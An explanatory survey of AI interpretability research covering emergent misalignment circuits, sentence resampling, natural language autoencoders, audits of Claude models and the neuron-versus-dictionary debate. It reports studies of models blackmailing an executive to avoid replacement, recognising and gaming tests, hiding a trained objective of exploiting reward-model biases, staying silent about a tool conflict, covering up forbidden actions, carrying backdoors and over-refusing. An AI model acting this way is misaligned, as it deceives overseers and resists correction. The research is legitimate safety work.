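Haseeb and Tahir (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, October 2026) looked for individual attention heads behind emergent misalignment, a behaviour that can't be identified from any single token. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They trained three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

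For each version, they averaged the activations over 50 misaligned answers and subtracted the average over 50 aligned ones. The result is a direction v. They then patched each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured

effect = cos(h_patched, v) − cos(h_original, v)

where h is the residual stream at the last prompt token after layer 23, and cos is the cosine similarity. Three heads ranked among the top five in all three versions.

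A head could score well because it affects the style or subject of the answers, which may also be part of v. Haseeb and Tahir therefore replaced the top five heads' outputs with the original model's while each version wrote freely.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing five chosen heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
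| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. The causal evidence came from the replacement, since the direction only helped identify which heads to test. Each percentage for the full model and the chosen heads comes from 144 answers to just nine prompts, so the exact values are uncertain.

Results on the same nine prompts show that the probability a model assigns to prepared answers is a poor substitute for having it write its own. The medical version gave the prepared aligned answers a slightly higher average log-probability per token than the prepared misaligned ones, yet 38.9% of the answers it wrote were misaligned.

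### Changing a sentence and letting the model continue

Resampling methods change the text instead of the activations. Bogdan and colleagues cut a solution off before a chosen sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and kept the continuations whose next sentence had a different meaning. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence:

importance = KL(answers with a different sentence, answers with the original)

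If the accounting agent reports the error in 80% of continuations with a sentence and 40% without it, the sentence's importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was initially heading towards 20, which is wrong because it counts a leading zero. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence did not reveal this, because it had not yet done the calculation. Across 20 solutions, sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered earlier steps mattered more than those in which it carried out calculations.

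Deleting a sentence doesn't show its effect if the model writes the same idea again later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resamples until the idea stays out of the text. The researchers tested four models, including one with 235 billion parameters, in a scenario where an AI system can blackmail an executive to avoid replacement. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence barely changed the outcome, with an importance of 0.001 to 0.003. In a two-way choice near 50%, that would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect.

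This evidence concerns only the written reasoning. As Macar and colleagues acknowledge, a model could have an internal tendency towards self-preservation that never appears in its text.

The replacement text also has to be something the model might write. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect, while sentences with similar meanings that the model produced at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. Noise causes a similar problem in activation patching.

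Researchers can rerun agents in the same way, but changing one step also resamples every later random choice. *ReplayRCA* (2026) controls for this by repeating the agent's original action as a placebo. If reruns of a failed run succeed 40% of the time with a new action and 35% with the original one, the new action raised the success rate by five percentage points, not 40. Conversations are harder to rerun because a real user might have responded differently to a changed reply. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of the model's replies and replays the user's recorded messages.

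Resampling requires only the ability to continue the text from a chosen point, without access to activations. However, it reveals nothing about heads, layers or features, and it takes a lot of computation. At the sentence length Bogdan and colleagues observed, 5,000 tokens contain about 170 sentences. Continuing 100 times from each, with 2,500 tokens left on average, takes about 43 million tokens for one run of the accounting agent.

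A researcher with access to the activations could use resampling to find a sentence that sharply changes the agent's chance of reporting, patch attention heads at the point where the agent starts that sentence, and let it finish freely. Like the original experiment, this would test causation, since it would intervene on the model's internals and measure what the agent does.

It would work only if such a sentence exists. Macar and colleagues gave a model misleading hints about multiple-choice questions, then moved increasingly long portions of its reasoning into prompts without the hint. The model became more likely to choose the hinted answer as the portion grew, usually gradually. If the accounting agent's decision builds up in the same way, no single site accounts for most of it, and a researcher would have to patch many sites at once across the whole text.

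## What frontier developers use, and the dispute over full explanation

An audit of a frontier model often begins with a long transcript in which the model did something strange. Patching is hard to apply to such a transcript, and the auditors have only a vague idea of the cause, so they rely mostly on methods that show what the model represents at one point in its processing, but not how it computed that representation.

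### Directions and features in audits of Claude

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) note in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the best method was simple. It derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

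The 8% figure is hard to interpret because subtracting a direction can have side effects, and this subtraction only partially removed the model's awareness of being tested. Still, the experiment showed that the original 0% could not be trusted.

Auditors of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, also used learned features. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the audit, they trained a sparse autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that most influenced an action. These features had labels including "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". As with the two features for green, these labels need a causal test before anyone relies on them.

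### Turning an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences instead of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes an explanation. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only that explanation and tries to rebuild h. With ĥ for the rebuilt activation, training minimises

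loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

A copy of the model has never met an activation in place of a word, so at first the verbalizer writes nonsense. Training therefore has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
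2. The verbalizer writes its own explanations, and reinforcement learning rewards those from which the reconstructor gets closest to h. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far.

The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If, for illustration, the two averages were 0.15 and 0.50, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The first stage usually reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

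The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, for instance by hiding information in sentence order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

False statements are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a chronicle that the text never names. Such errors were about equally common throughout training. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check only claims about the text the model was reading. Auditors care most about claims about what the model believes or intends,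 and nobody can check those in the same way.

Editing an explanation gives some causal evidence. The researchers returned to the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6, and changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse. They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference between them to the model at the line break. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the steering worked only about half the time.

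That edit may just have promoted the word "mouse". In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd numbers more common, and a random direction had less effect. Since the edit named no number, it must have worked through something that influences the choice. But the behaviour is fragile and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

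### What the explanations found

The most convincing example from an audit involves an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had inferred the user's native language. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but not the answers. They found such examples in the training data, which confirmed the guess without relying on the NLA.

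The NLA also picked up signs that a model had recognised a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if any explanation referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the models never mentioned a test in their writing. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Steering towards or away from test awareness moved the measure in the expected direction.

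On a blackmail test, though, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed. The sample of 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage, and even the tokens next to it showed no sign of awareness. The measure can compare one set of prompts with another, but a low score doesn't show that a model failed to recognise the test.

In another experiment, AI agents had to find a model's hidden objective. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's behavior without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They contained a feature for chocolate in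 recipes but no clear feature for reward-model bias.

Two choices favoured the NLA. It started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it inherited that model's knowledge of the invented documents, while the sparse autoencoder learned from general text. The researchers also used a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer named individual biases but not reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

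NLAs are also slow, since describing each activation takes about 500 tokens. Describing one activation for each of the 5,000 tokens in the accounting agent's run would take 2.5 million tokens. That is far less than the 43 million needed to resample every sentence, but the result would be descriptions rather than measured effects.

### The Jacobian lens and what a circuit adds

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a simpler readout. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. Anthropic averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. It then uses the map to turn an activation into a list of words for what the model represents at that point.

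Some positions have very noisy slopes, which can spoil the average. If nine positions have a slope of 0.5 and a tenth has −4.5, the average is zero. The improved J++ lens, from October 2026, groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. It more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

| Method | What it can provide | What it leaves out |
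|---|---|---|
| Steering direction | A causal test of a concept the researcher already has in mind | How the model computes the concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features, including unexpected ones | Whatever the dictionary misses |
| NLA | A detailed hypothesis in plain language | Which part of the activation supports it, and whether it is true |
| Jacobian lens | Words for intermediate concepts, at little cost | How those concepts combine |
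| Circuit or attribution graph | The route from one representation to the next and to the answer | Behaviour on other prompts, and steps hidden in error nodes |

One audit used both an NLA and an attribution graph. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum whose answer is 491, using a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The attribution graph supported this and showed an "ends in 91" feature from the original sum outweighing an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

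Knowing the mechanism can also suggest a precise repair. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers. It answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompt stated a harmful purpose. They found that features for detecting harm combined with a refusal feature to lower attention to the correct option. Steering against that refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. A readout of only "harm" and "refusal" would not have explained why the model chose the wrong option.

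### Why Anthropic and DeepMind changed course

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Part of the reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more of what matters. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers need to find the causes of such behaviour now.

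Lindsey argues that when a model's reasoning is less informative, it is more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect the model's activations directly. The team is also doing new research to describe a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues recommend choosing a practical task that stands in for a safety goal, such as extracting a secret objective trained into a model. They advise trying prompting, probes and steering first, and developing more complicated methods only if these fail.

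Much of this advice comes from their experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without learning whether this made them more useful. It then compared simple probes with classifiers built from a few autoencoder features. The team had predicted that the interpretable classifiers would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models.

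Nanda and colleagues still consider dictionaries powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. They recommend collecting labelled examples instead when a researcher already knows what to look for. They see near-complete reverse engineering as far out of reach, partly because of self-repair, persistent reconstruction errors and behaviour that spans many steps. However, they don't rule it out or ask everyone to stop pursuing it.

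### Neurons or learned features

The case for dictionaries rests largely on the claim that neurons are unreadable. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that this claim is mistaken. If he is right, researchers can study the model directly, without training a dictionary or introducing reconstruction error.

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, examines each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

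He attributes much of the apparent confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to neighbouring concepts as it develops. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He also cites InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After he changed the architecture but not the size or the training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

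The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Someone who sees only the final examples could reasonably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the number also depends on how one treats weak activations and closely related meanings, and he considers it a rough guide.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gives more precise measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the experts chosen for each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. After a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from the description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

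These results are good evidence that strong activations follow recognisable patterns, but both headline figures are less impressive than they look. Passages that strongly activate a neuron are easy to tell from random text, and even the overly broad description "the word stop" could pass that test. A 2.9% increase in loss can matter more than it seems. In the invented example for GPT-4, ten times as much training compute lowered a loss of 2.00 by 0.18. An increase of 2.9%, or 0.058, would cancel the gain from roughly doubling the compute.

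In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the sparsity holds in other models by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the loss increase at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore need much longer explanations even if their neurons are perfectly readable.

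What neurons write to the residual stream provides further evidence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented related concepts.

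Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tested neurons on practical tasks. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This fits DeepMind's experience that units people can interpret are not necessarily the best detectors.

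The evidence so far suggests that researchers may not need to train a dictionary before they can interpret a model. It doesn't show that neurons are always the better unit of analysis. When a concept is spread over many neurons, a single feature or direction may be easier to test.

### Whether partial explanations are enough

The strongest argument for partial explanations is that they already work. Researchers found that Sonnet 4.5's test score was misleading and traced the Russian answers to faulty data without fully explaining either model.

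In both cases, however, the researchers had a warning. The test score had dropped suspiciously in one, and anyone could see the Russian answers in the other. Researchers have no such warning of a danger that has never appeared in a transcript. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this point in reply to Goodfire. Reverse engineering was originally meant partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so an explanation should be judged by how well it holds on unfamiliar prompts, including ones unlike the text used to describe the neurons.

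An NLA may miss exactly the information needed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, may be unable to describe the trigger even when mechanistic methods can detect it. Full explanation would give researchers a reason to believe that no important mechanism is missing, which no list of successful audits can do.

*Reverse engineering*, a survey of the field, associates this more ambitious work with researchers including Leo Gao, who led the study of GPT-4's dictionaries. The survey estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time. In a 2024 reply to Bushnaq (2024) in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Gao proposed judging dictionaries by how much effective training compute the model loses when researchers insert the reconstruction, and by whether researchers can state conditions that are both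 necessary and sufficient for each feature to activate. The description "the word stop" would fail the second test because it gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one.

With this, researchers seeking a full explanation can measure their progress before they have one. Nanda and colleagues would still judge such work by its results on practical tasks, because nobody knows how small the error must be before an explanation becomes useful. Gao's measures are better for checking whether an explanation is complete, and practical tasks are better for deciding which methods to use in the next audit.

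Some critics go further and doubt the aim itself, including Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. The growing number of neurons needed per token and the amount of rare knowledge a model stores both support this doubt. An accurate account of every mechanism might be so long that no person could use it. In that case no one could understand the whole model, but individual mechanisms could still be useful, since the repair to Haiku's refusals needed only one.

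### Whether automated researchers change the cost

Full explanation looks less hopeless if AI agents can do most of the analysis. Cammarata expects agents to run experiments on neurons at a scale no human team could match. In a study by Tigges and colleagues, agents have already written descriptions of neurons and then composed texts that activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a demanding check because the agents had to predict how neurons would respond to text that didn't exist when they formed the descriptions.

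More experiments also produce more chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts how researchers found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon because they tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If agents test a million neurons for an effect that no neuron has, and accept a 5% chance of a false positive on each test, they will report about 50,000 false discoveries. Stricter thresholds and fresh data can prevent this, but both require more runs of the model.

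Agents can also look in the wrong place. In the search for Haiku's hidden objective, agents that could search only the general text from the first stage of training found the invented documents almost immediately. Those that could also search data from later stages did worse. They seemed to assume that misalignment comes from later training, so they spent most of their effort there.
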